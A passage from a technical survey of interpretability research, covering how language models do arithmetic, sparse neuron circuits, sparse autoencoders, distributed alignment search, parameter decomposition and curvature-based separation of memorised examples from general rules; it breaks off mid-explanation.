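Kantamneni and Tegmark found which layers read the two numbers' helices and which read the helix of the sum, but they could not isolate the computation that turns the first two into the third. On some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and rounding down, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activity, so it probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about numbers. They allow that the helix method may be one of several the models use for addition.

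### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described arithmetic in the same kinds of model differently. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to remainders, digit patterns or the size of one of the numbers. Many small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between a proper algorithm and memorisation.

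In Meta's openly available Llama3-8B model, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for one arithmetic operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic. Disabling all the neurons matched to a heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less.

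The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the result leaves remainder 3 after division by 5 is periodic, with period 5. A neuron that responds to a range of results looks like one peak of a wave with a long period. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons carry out one procedure together or only add up separate hints.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for a joint procedure in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, for example, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not use a clock with 12 positions, as a network trained on modular addition does. For many of the month questions the model got wrong, patching showed that it had still computed the correct sum.

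Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of this addition, for plain numbers as well as for months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct angle for the sum. Each neuron in a group holds part of the rule, in the sense used for the toy networks.

The extra periods increase the right answer's lead, as extra frequencies do in modular addition. If every wave has a height of 1 and peaks at the correct answer, then with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the correct answer scores 4 and an answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81. Adding periods 20 and 50 raises the correct answer's score to 6, while any wrong answer that is off by less than 100 scores at most 3.5.

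### The case for small sets of neurons

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of layer 18. Without them, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead switched off every other neuron in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. This is remarkably local for a skill that covers numbers, dates and times. But they left all the other layers untouched, including those that prepare the numbers and those that turn the sum into an answer.

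Models also seem to use the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is presented in a different format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They ranked neurons separately for each format, and the rankings agreed most for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer recovered almost all of the late layers' performance. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

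The repair doesn't necessarily mean that copying revived a skill in the failed run. By the late layers, the activity in the successful run may already contain the answer, in which case copying it just supplies that answer. Naganna and colleagues have at least found neurons that carry the answer, since copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

For language itself, the strongest result comes from Transluce, a research organisation that studies the inner workings of AI models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. They judged circuits by two standards:

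- Faithfulness: if all the other neurons are held at their average activity, the model still prefers the right form of the verb.
- Completeness: if the circuit's own neurons are held at their average, the preference disappears.

About 200 of the model's over 450,000 neurons came close to meeting both standards. The test included sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

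Earlier researchers often concluded that single neurons were a poor unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to what those researchers measured. Measuring the output of a whole block of neurons, after the outgoing weights have mixed their activity, gave circuits about 100 times larger than measuring each neuron before the mixing. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activity as patterns that are rarely active.

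They found similar structure in how the model answers a question that takes two steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method traced 257 neurons for this question. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

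This is good evidence that single neurons can have a consistent, understandable role, but weaker evidence that a whole skill is confined to a small set of neurons. The verb test only measures the choice between a singular and a plural form, and holding the other neurons at their average keeps whatever they contribute to every sentence. The 200 neurons are enough to decide between "is" and "are", but nobody has shown that they are enough to produce a grammatical sentence. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead forces most of a model's weights to zero during training, which produces small circuits but makes the model somewhat less capable.

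### Sparse for one input, spread over all inputs

A toy network shows how a skill can look local or distributed depending on how many inputs one examines. Suppose it must give answers from 0 to 999 and has three kinds of neuron:

| Kind of neuron | Number of neurons | Answers each one supports |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 500 |
| Remainder after division by 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Range of ten, such as 150 to 159 | 100 | 10 |

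Each neuron adds 1 to the score of every answer it supports. For the answer 158, the active neurons are "even", "remainder 3" and "150 to 159". Only 158 gets a score of 3, so the circuit for this answer has three neurons. The circuit for 721 also has three neurons, none of which are in the circuit for 158. Covering every answer takes all 107 neurons.

Deletion tests on this network can be misleading. Removing the "even" neuron creates a tie for half of all answers, while removing a single range neuron affects only 1% of them. Someone who ranks neurons by their average effect would put the range neurons last and might discard them, even though the network needs them as a group.

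Nikankin and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Keeping an operation working across many problems took about 200 neurons per layer, but disabling just 25 per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so each added operation increases the total. Arora and colleagues likewise define circuits so that their neurons can vary by input.

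Liu and Lu's networks are probably less sparse even for a single input. A ReLU neuron whose incoming weights are two waves is active for about half of all sums, so a typical sum would involve about half of the periodic neurons. For language models, it would help to know how the combined set of neurons grows with more inputs. The skill would be local if the set levelled off at a few hundred neurons, but if it kept growing, each small circuit would be a sample of a much larger set.

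### What an unknown rule leaves unchecked

For modular addition, researchers have the complete table of answers, an exact set of weights that produces it and a list of the false training labels. They have none of these for most skills of pretrained language models. Nobody can write out every correct sentence, or say which answers a model memorised from its training text. Even for 27 + 35, a model could have seen the answer many times in training.

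As a result, researchers can't classify the neurons outside a circuit. A neuron that makes no difference on the test sentences might hold a memorised case, a rare exception to the rule or part of an unrelated skill. In the small networks, researchers can check whether such a neuron helps reproduce a false label. They can't do this in the arithmetic studies of pretrained models, so those studies provide little evidence about whether a rule and memorised cases share neurons. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues also identified their neurons using only problems the model had solved, which excludes cases where a memorised answer may have overridden the rule.

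The descriptions of the rule partly reflect what researchers looked for. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic by looking at neurons for patterns a person would recognise, which they list as a limitation.

According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models with similar wave-like representations of numbers can function in fundamentally different ways, so finding waves doesn't show which procedure a model uses, either. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether waves appear at all depends on how the text is split into tokens. A filter that kept only waves might therefore recover the rule from one language model and destroy it in another.

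Researchers could plant known false answers in the training text of a larger model, as Du and colleagues did with small ones. This would give them the missing list of memorised cases. For a skill such as addition, they could then test whether the neurons used for it also store the false answers. For most of what language models do, they would still lack a complete rule to compare the result with.

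## Tools that look for patterns in neuron activity

To extract an unknown rule from a language model, a tool would have to work without the user specifying the rule's form. Sparse autoencoders come closest, because they need neither labels nor a theory of the task. But in a test where researchers knew the true patterns, three of four sparse autoencoder designs missed more than 90% of them. Distributed alignment search can find a variable that is spread over a whole layer, but the user has to propose the variable first.

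### Three colours in two neurons

Both tools are meant to handle superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity over several of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons that represent red, green and blue, and whose activity can be negative. Red has the activity (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which form three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. When several colours are present, their activities add up.

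To read a colour back, we multiply the activity by that colour's pattern, entry by entry, and add the products to get a score. We then apply ReLU to each score.

| Colours present | Activity | Scores for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout identifies one or two colours correctly, but three cancel out. Varying strengths cause a similar confusion, because red at a third of its full strength gives the same activity as full red with green and blue at two thirds. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

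Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate how many features can be active at once before the readout fails. In one of their examples, 25 neurons hold 50 equally strong features, and any two features' patterns overlap by 1/7 or −1/7. Each active feature adds 1 to its own score and either 1/7 or −1/7 to every other feature's score. With three active, each of them scores at least 5/7 and every inactive feature scores at most 3/7, so a threshold can separate them. With four active, an active feature and an inactive one can both score 4/7, so the readout can fail.

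That limit of three applies to the worst possible combination of features. Most combinations are easier, and in another example the same 25 neurons correctly identify a set of six. In general, with d neurons and n features in a good arrangement, the number of active features that can always be identified correctly grows as √d. When features are active at random, the readout almost always works up to a number proportional to d/log n. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 neurons with a million features could handle about 100 active features in the worst case and about 720 in a typical one.

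These theorems assume the patterns are already known. In a trained network, the patterns are unknown and have to be learned from neuron activity, which is the hard part.

### Memorised examples that look like features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether networks also store memorised examples in superposition (*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, 2023). Their artificial inputs had 10,000 possible features, each absent 99.9% of the time, so a typical input contained about ten. A small network had to compress each input into two neurons and then reconstruct it.

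With few training examples, the patterns for the 10,000 features looked like a disordered cloud, but the activities for the examples were evenly spaced around a circle, like the three colours. The network had given each example its own direction and ignored what the examples had in common. With many thousands of examples, the network instead represented features that the examples shared. It arranged five of these features in a regular pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. With an intermediate number of examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and test error peaked, which is a case of double descent without any false labels.

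Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same stages, but the general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody found out why. Jermyn also varied how rare the features were. The networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, and changing the weight decay did not affect this threshold. The pattern was less clear in networks with more than two hidden neurons.

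Another of Jermyn's tests is closer to the coexistence that Liu and Lu studied. Among 30,000 training examples, one appeared five times. The network represented that example along its own direction in the same two neurons as four general features.

So a memorised example and a general feature can take the same form, and a tool that looks for directions in activity would return both. Counting the inputs that activate each direction might help separate them, since a general feature should respond to many new inputs and a memorised example to hardly any, although a rare part of a rule would also respond to few. The toy network also only had to copy its inputs. Du and colleagues found that in an arithmetic network, a false label can instead sit inside neurons that carry the rule. Such a label might not have a direction of its own.

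### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activity x of one layer of another network, and describes it as a sum of patterns of which only a few are active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

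loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The encoder turns the activity into a list z of non-negative strengths, one per pattern. There are often 16 to 64 times as many patterns as neurons. The patterns are the columns of W_dec, and together they make up the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of strength. Newer designs often limit the number of active patterns directly. For example, TopK keeps only the k strongest.

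In the colour example, red and green at strength 1 each reproduce the activity (0.5, 0.87) exactly, but so do red and green at strength 2 each with blue at strength 1. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so it favours the correct one.

However, the autoencoder also has to learn the patterns, and the same penalty can make it learn the wrong ones. A single "yellow" pattern of (0.5, 0.87) would describe the activity with a penalty of only λ. If red and green often occur together, learning yellow lowers the loss, and the reconstruction is still perfect. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

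### How many true patterns they find

Korznikov and colleagues measured this on artificial activity. They mixed 3,200 known patterns in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of patterns and the correct sparsity. The table shows how many true patterns each design recovered.

| Design | All patterns equally common | Some patterns much rarer than others |
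|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three failing designs still accounted for roughly 70% of the variance in the activity. When the patterns varied in frequency, which is more realistic, all four designs found the most common ones and missed nearly all the rare ones. That bias might even help separate a rule from memorised cases, because a general rule applies to many inputs and a memorised case to one. But the designs would also miss any part of a rule that is rarely needed.

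Researchers can't count true patterns in a real language model, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on Google's Gemma-2-2B by training autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, each pattern had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their patterns could be explained, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

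The comparison is a little unfair to the fully trained autoencoders, because training still adjusted the unrestricted parts of the others, and a limit of 37 degrees lets more than a third of a pattern's squared length come from training. But if such different dictionaries score almost the same, we can't tell from the scores which one matches the network.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Another test is whether the patterns are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They fitted some probes to the raw activity of Gemma-2-9B and others to the strengths of a few autoencoder patterns. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data. Including autoencoder probes among the options changed which method they picked on 14 tasks and slightly lowered the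 average result.

The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, where a list of meaningful concepts might keep a probe from fitting accidents of the sample. The autoencoders didn't help more when there were few examples, when the classes were very unequal, or when up to half of the probe's training labels were flipped. (The language model itself had not learned this noise.) On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language, the autoencoder probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. The probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a pattern for scientific equipment, and dropping the less relevant patterns improved its results.

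The same gap appears on artificial data with known features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), probes fitted with correct labels had an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no errors, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Better autoencoder designs have not closed the gap so far. The autoencoder in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier ones on a standard benchmark, but it was only marginally better on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

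These results matter less for discovering rules than they might seem to, because a probe needs labels for what it is meant to find and so can't discover an unknown rule. An autoencoder could do worse than a probe on every known concept and still be the only tool that finds an unknown one. The greater concern is that an autoencoder that misses many known features probably misses many unknown ones too.

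There is some evidence that these tools can do something close to telling a rule from a shortcut. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses autoencoder directions to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and to find where a transformer stops using features that combine properly and uses spurious ones instead.

### New combinations of familiar features

A general rule has to work when familiar features occur in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether probes and autoencoders do. The three colours show the difficulty. Suppose a probe for red sees only red with green and green with blue during training. A natural choice is the line halfway between the two activities, which gives each mixture the following score:

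| Mixture | Activity | Score, 1.5 × first + 0.87 × second |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green (training) | 0.5, 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Green and blue (training) | −1, 0 | −1.5 |
| Red and blue (new) | 0.5, −0.87 | 0 |

The probe classifies every training mixture correctly, but its output for the new one doesn't indicate whether red is present, although it is. Someone who knew the three patterns could identify red and blue by searching for the sparsest combination that gives (0.5, −0.87).

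Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with up to 10,000 features. Given the true patterns, a search run separately for each input was right about 97% of the time on new combinations. Autoencoders did much worse, either because their encoder has to produce the strengths in a single step learned from the training combinations or because their patterns were wrong. Replacing the encoder with the search hardly helped, so the main problem was the patterns.

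An older method, which alternates between searching for the patterns' strengths and improving the patterns themselves, did better than the autoencoders. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Unlike the autoencoders, it also improved with more data. At 10,000 features it failed too, because it no longer found the right patterns. On Gemma-2-2B it averaged 95.8% over eight text classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activity. Those tasks did not test new combinations, because no public collection of real text withholds known combinations.

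If features are sparse, neuron activity often contains the information needed to find them. The unsolved problem is learning a large dictionary of features. A better learning method could make this approach much stronger without requiring anyone to know the rule in advance.

### Proposing a variable and searching for it

Distributed alignment search starts from a guess about the rule. Its standard example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A user might guess that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The search looks for the first of these results as follows:

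1. Choose a layer, and run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Rotate the layer's activity for both inputs, so that each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of neurons.
3. Copy a few chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the answer with what the guessed algorithm would give if its intermediate result came from the source.
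5. Adjust the rotation to make the two agree more often, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The final score is the share of new pairs on which they agree.

An example with two neurons shows why the rotation is needed. Let p be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 otherwise, and define q the same way for the second pair. The first neuron's activity is p + q, and the second's is p − q. A base input with p = q = 1 gives the activity (2, 0), and a source input with p = q = −1 gives (−2, 0). Replacing only the base's p with the source's should give p = −1 and q = 1, so the answer should change to no.

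| Copied from the source | Activity | p and q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −2, 0 | −1, −1 | Yes |
| Second neuron | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Rotated coordinate for p | 0, −2 | −1, 1 | No |

Neither neuron holds p, but rotating the activity by 45 degrees separates p from q. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar case in a trained network, where an earlier search found no set of neurons that behaved like the intermediate results, but a rotation revealed them.

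This search gives better evidence than a probe because it tests whether changing the variable changes the answer. It also works when every neuron carries a mixture of variables. But researchers have to guess the variable themselves, and if they guess wrong, a low score doesn't show what the network does instead.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

A rotation assumes that the variable lies in a flat subspace of the activity. Some networks seem to store variables in curved arrangements, so one might allow a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map's flexibility, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof requires that the network is large enough, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that every answer can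 be reached from each layer. They consider these conditions reasonable for real networks.

If a layer's activity identifies the input exactly, a flexible enough map can assign each activity pattern whatever value the algorithm needs. It can then send each swapped combination of values to an activity pattern that produces the required answer. The map itself carries out the algorithm, much as a flexible probe can learn its task on its own.

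Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences that introduce two people and then describe one giving something to the other, where the model has to name the recipient. The proposed variable was the order in which the names appear. A flexible map reached almost perfect agreement in the models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. On the task with pairs of objects, a flexible map scored over 80% in an untrained network.

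Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters), their score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear maps, but say they can't justify that preference formally.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of what the network does. A good explanation, they argue, should predict how the network behaves on inputs not used in the search. This is a natural standard for extracting a general rule, since a rule is only worth extracting if it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this reply some support, because their flexible map failed when the people in the test sentences had names that were absent from the sentences used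 to fit it.

### A carry that the model does not use

Requiring the map to be linear isn't a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose one neuron records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (1) but affects nothing. A second neuron makes the verb plural when it is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so they give (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

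Copying the coordinate along the diagonal between the two neurons from the second sentence to the first changes the activity to (0, 0.5) and makes the verb plural. The test wrongly suggests that the network uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

They found a more realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the last digits to the tens. If the model stores that carry, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions that passed the test. Removing those dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them.

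This doesn't prove that the dimensions are unused, because the model could have compensated for the loss. But the result is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding that neurons in the same model add numbers by combining angles, which doesn't involve carrying digits. A guess about how a model adds can be plausible and pass the test but still be wrong.

### What each tool assumes

| Tool | Assumption about the activity | What the user must supply |
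|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A flat boundary separates the classes | Labels for the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Patterns add up, and few are active at once | Only activity |
| Distributed alignment search with rotations | The variable occupies a flat subspace | An algorithm with that variable |
| The same search with flexible maps | Almost none | An algorithm, and a test on new kinds of input |

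Only the sparse autoencoder could find a rule that nobody has proposed, but it assumes that few patterns are active at once, which isn't true of every rule. In the exact solution for addition modulo 113, all 56 frequencies are active for every sum, so a penalty on active patterns doesn't push an autoencoder to separate them. It might instead find one pattern for each of the 113 answers, since only one answer is active at a time.

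Such a pattern could still be useful, because it would respond to 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 0 + 5, including pairs that were not in the training set, and someone looking at the list could recognise addition. A memorised sum might appear as a pattern that responds to a single pair. If so, someone could extract the rule without knowing about waves by keeping only the patterns that respond to many pairs, although this would not explain how the neurons compute the answer. Liu and Lu's networks would be a good place to try this, because the true sums and the false labels are both known. If the autoencoder's patterns pointed to the sum, researchers could then use distributed alignment search to check whether the network treats it as a single variable.

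## Tools that take a network's weights apart

Liu and Lu recovered the addition rule by splitting the weights inside each neuron, which they could do because they knew the rule consisted of waves. Several newer tools also split weights but rely on more general assumptions. For some, the assumption is that a network uses only a few of its parts for any one input. For others, it is that each memorised example depends on weights that few other examples use. One of these tools removed most of the false labels from an image classifier and made it more accurate on new images. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on modular addition with false labels.

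A fair test there would require the tool to come close to frequency filtration's near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums and to leave a network that no longer reproduces most of the false labels. On a network trained only on random labels, the same tool should do no better than guessing.

### Parts that add up to the original weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list and splits it into components, each as long as the original list. A component can take a share of the weights of many neurons in several layers, and one neuron can contribute to many components. In principle, the method suits a rule that is spread across neurons and mixed with memorised material.

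There are endless ways to split a list. The mixed neuron filtered by hand earlier has the outgoing weights 2, 1, −2, 0. They are the sum of a wave (2, 0, −2, 0) and a memorised label (0, 1, 0, 0), but also of 1, 1, −1, 0 and 1, 0, −1, 0. Braun and colleagues therefore train the components with three aims, each with its own loss:

- Faithfulness: the components should add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum.
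- Minimality: the network should need few components for any one input. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, adds up the k components with the largest effects and runs the network with only those. The loss measures how far the output differs from the original network's.
- Simplicity: each component should involve as little machinery as possible. The loss is Σ |λ|ᵖ, where the λ's are the singular values of the active components' matrices and p is between 0 and 1.

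Singular values measure how many independent operations a matrix performs and how strong each one is. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value has rank one, so it reads a single pattern from its input and writes a single pattern to its output. With p = ½, one singular value of 1 adds 1 to the loss, while two of 0.5 add about 1.41, so the loss favours matrices that perform fewer independent operations.

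### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues first tried the method on a network that compresses five features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, much like the three colours stored in two neurons. Each feature uses its own column of weights, so the correct components are the columns. The method found all five with almost exactly the right directions, but their weights were about 11% too small.

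A harder toy network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. It spread each function across several neurons, so each neuron contributed to several functions. The method found a component for every function, and each component used much the same neurons for its function as the original network did. Removing half of the components, none of them needed for the current input, usually changed the output very little. But some components also computed part of a second function, and removing those changed the output more.

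Braun and colleagues then divided the 50 neurons between two layers. The method again found components for single functions, and these now spanned both layers, but more components mixed two functions than before. Tools such as sparse autoencoders are usually applied to one layer at a time, so they would capture only part of a function spread across two layers.

### Removing parts by random amounts

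The method worked only within a narrow range of settings, and every component used as much memory as the whole network. The user also had to guess k, the number of components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one parts and dropping k.

For each part and input, a small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

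m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays, one with g = 0.6 keeps between 60% and 100% of its weights, and one with g = 0 can disappear completely. The training loss penalises changes in the output, so g has to be high for parts that the input needs. It also penalises high values of g, so the other parts end up near zero.

On the toy networks, this version recovered the columns almost exactly, with little or no shrinkage. It also worked on a network with three layers of neurons, where the first method had failed. But the two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. The first had split the outgoing matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The new one found 50 parts that were nearly always active together and so formed a single large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong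 because k was badly chosen. They had not known the right answer for this matrix in advance, so even on a toy network the method's settings had determined what it appeared to find.

### Searching for the most damaging removal

Random removal can miss important parts that cancel each other out. Suppose 50 parts each add 0.1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing a random fraction of each part typically moves the score by about 0.3, but removing only the parts that subtract moves it by 5. Calling all 100 parts unimportant would be misleading.

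Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the most damaging combination of removals. This version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also penalises parts that are active on many inputs, to break up parts that do several unrelated jobs. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

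The parts were mostly easy to interpret. Some described what several attention heads did jointly, and the researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The reconstruction was less convincing. With all the parts in place, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important parts, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a loss the original model had already reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

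The parts also failed under a longer adversarial search. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare the predictions of the original and damaged models. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Still, a divergence of 25 means that removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant parts can wreck the model's predictions.

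### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split weight matrices in much larger models by linking each part of a matrix to a pattern in the model's activity. A sparse encoder, like the one in a sparse autoencoder, detects which patterns are present, and each pattern switches on one rank-one part. The parts must reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas the adversarial method depends heavily on a signal from the end of the model. Cao and colleagues split one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with eight billion parameters. They also split all 72 matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 small at once.

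To test interpretability, the researchers gave a language model four examples that activate one part and one that activates a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. Their method scored between 0.57 and 0.68, while the adversarial method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small and 0.20 and 0.22 on the two larger models. They also removed parts of Qwen-3-8B chosen to affect a particular feature. With their method, this was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

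The developers of the competing method made these comparisons, and they tested the adversarial method on single matrices from models much deeper than the one it was demonstrated on. Cao and colleagues also drop two of the adversarial method's requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that removing any combination of unimportant parts preserves the output. The parts they find may be easier to interpret partly because those parts have to satisfy fewer conditions.

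### What would happen to the waves

One can only infer from the toy results how parameter decomposition would treat modular addition. It would probably split the incoming weights into columns rather than waves. The toy networks' first matrix split into columns because a column matters only when its input is present. In Liu and Lu's networks, the weights for the number 3 likewise matter only when 3 is one of the numbers being added. For P = 113, there would be 226 such columns, and each sum would use two of them.

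The weights could instead be split into waves. A wave with any phase is a mixture of one cosine and one sine, so each of the 56 frequencies needs two parts for the first number and two for the second. That makes 224 parts, all active for every sum. The columns do much better on minimality, but each would contain both the rule's weights and memorised ones.

The outgoing weights look more promising. A tool might split them into waves, or into one part for each of the 113 answers. Either way, a researcher could count how many sums each part is important for and keep only the parts that are important for many, as with an autoencoder's patterns.

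One obstacle is that a network may have more frequencies than it needs. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found that a network trained on modular addition still worked when any single frequency was removed but failed as more were removed. If a sum needs only some of the frequencies, a method that looks for the fewest necessary parts has to choose among them, and the choice may be arbitrary.

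The other obstacle is that these methods are designed to preserve everything the network does, including its mistakes. At 80% noise, the weights that store memorised answers also disturb the network's answers to unseen sums, so a method could correctly identify those weights as important for sums they didn't memorise. Counting how many sums each weight matters for would then separate the rule from memorisation less well.

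### Why memorised examples can lie in flat directions

Another way to split weights is by loss curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. A direction is flat if the error barely changes.

Suppose a network has two weights and 100 training examples. All the examples use the first weight, and only one, which the network has memorised, uses the second. If we change the weights by x and y from their trained values, the extra loss is

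- ½x² for each of the 99 ordinary examples
- ½x² + 10y² for the memorised example

For the memorised example alone, the curvature (the second derivative of the loss) is 1 in the first direction and 20 in the second. Averaged over all 100 examples, the extra loss is ½x² + 0.1y², so the curvature is still 1 in the first direction but only 0.2 in the second. The second direction, which is the memorised weight, is the sharper of the two for its own example but the flatter for the whole dataset.

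Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use this difference to edit networks. Earlier researchers had linked memorisation with high curvature because they looked at one example at a time. Merullo and colleagues average over many examples and remove the flattest directions.

The method works only if memorised examples use different directions. If five examples in the toy network relied on the second weight in the same way, its average curvature would also be 1, and curvature would not distinguish it from the shared weight.

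### Editing a matrix by its curvature

A real matrix has too many weights for anyone to calculate the curvature in every direction exactly. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs two smaller tables for each matrix. Table A records how the activities entering the matrix vary together, and table G does the same for the gradients at its output. The edit then works as follows:

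1. Find the main directions vⱼ of A, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of G, with strengths λᵢ.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one parts, Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Give each part the curvature λᵢμⱼ.
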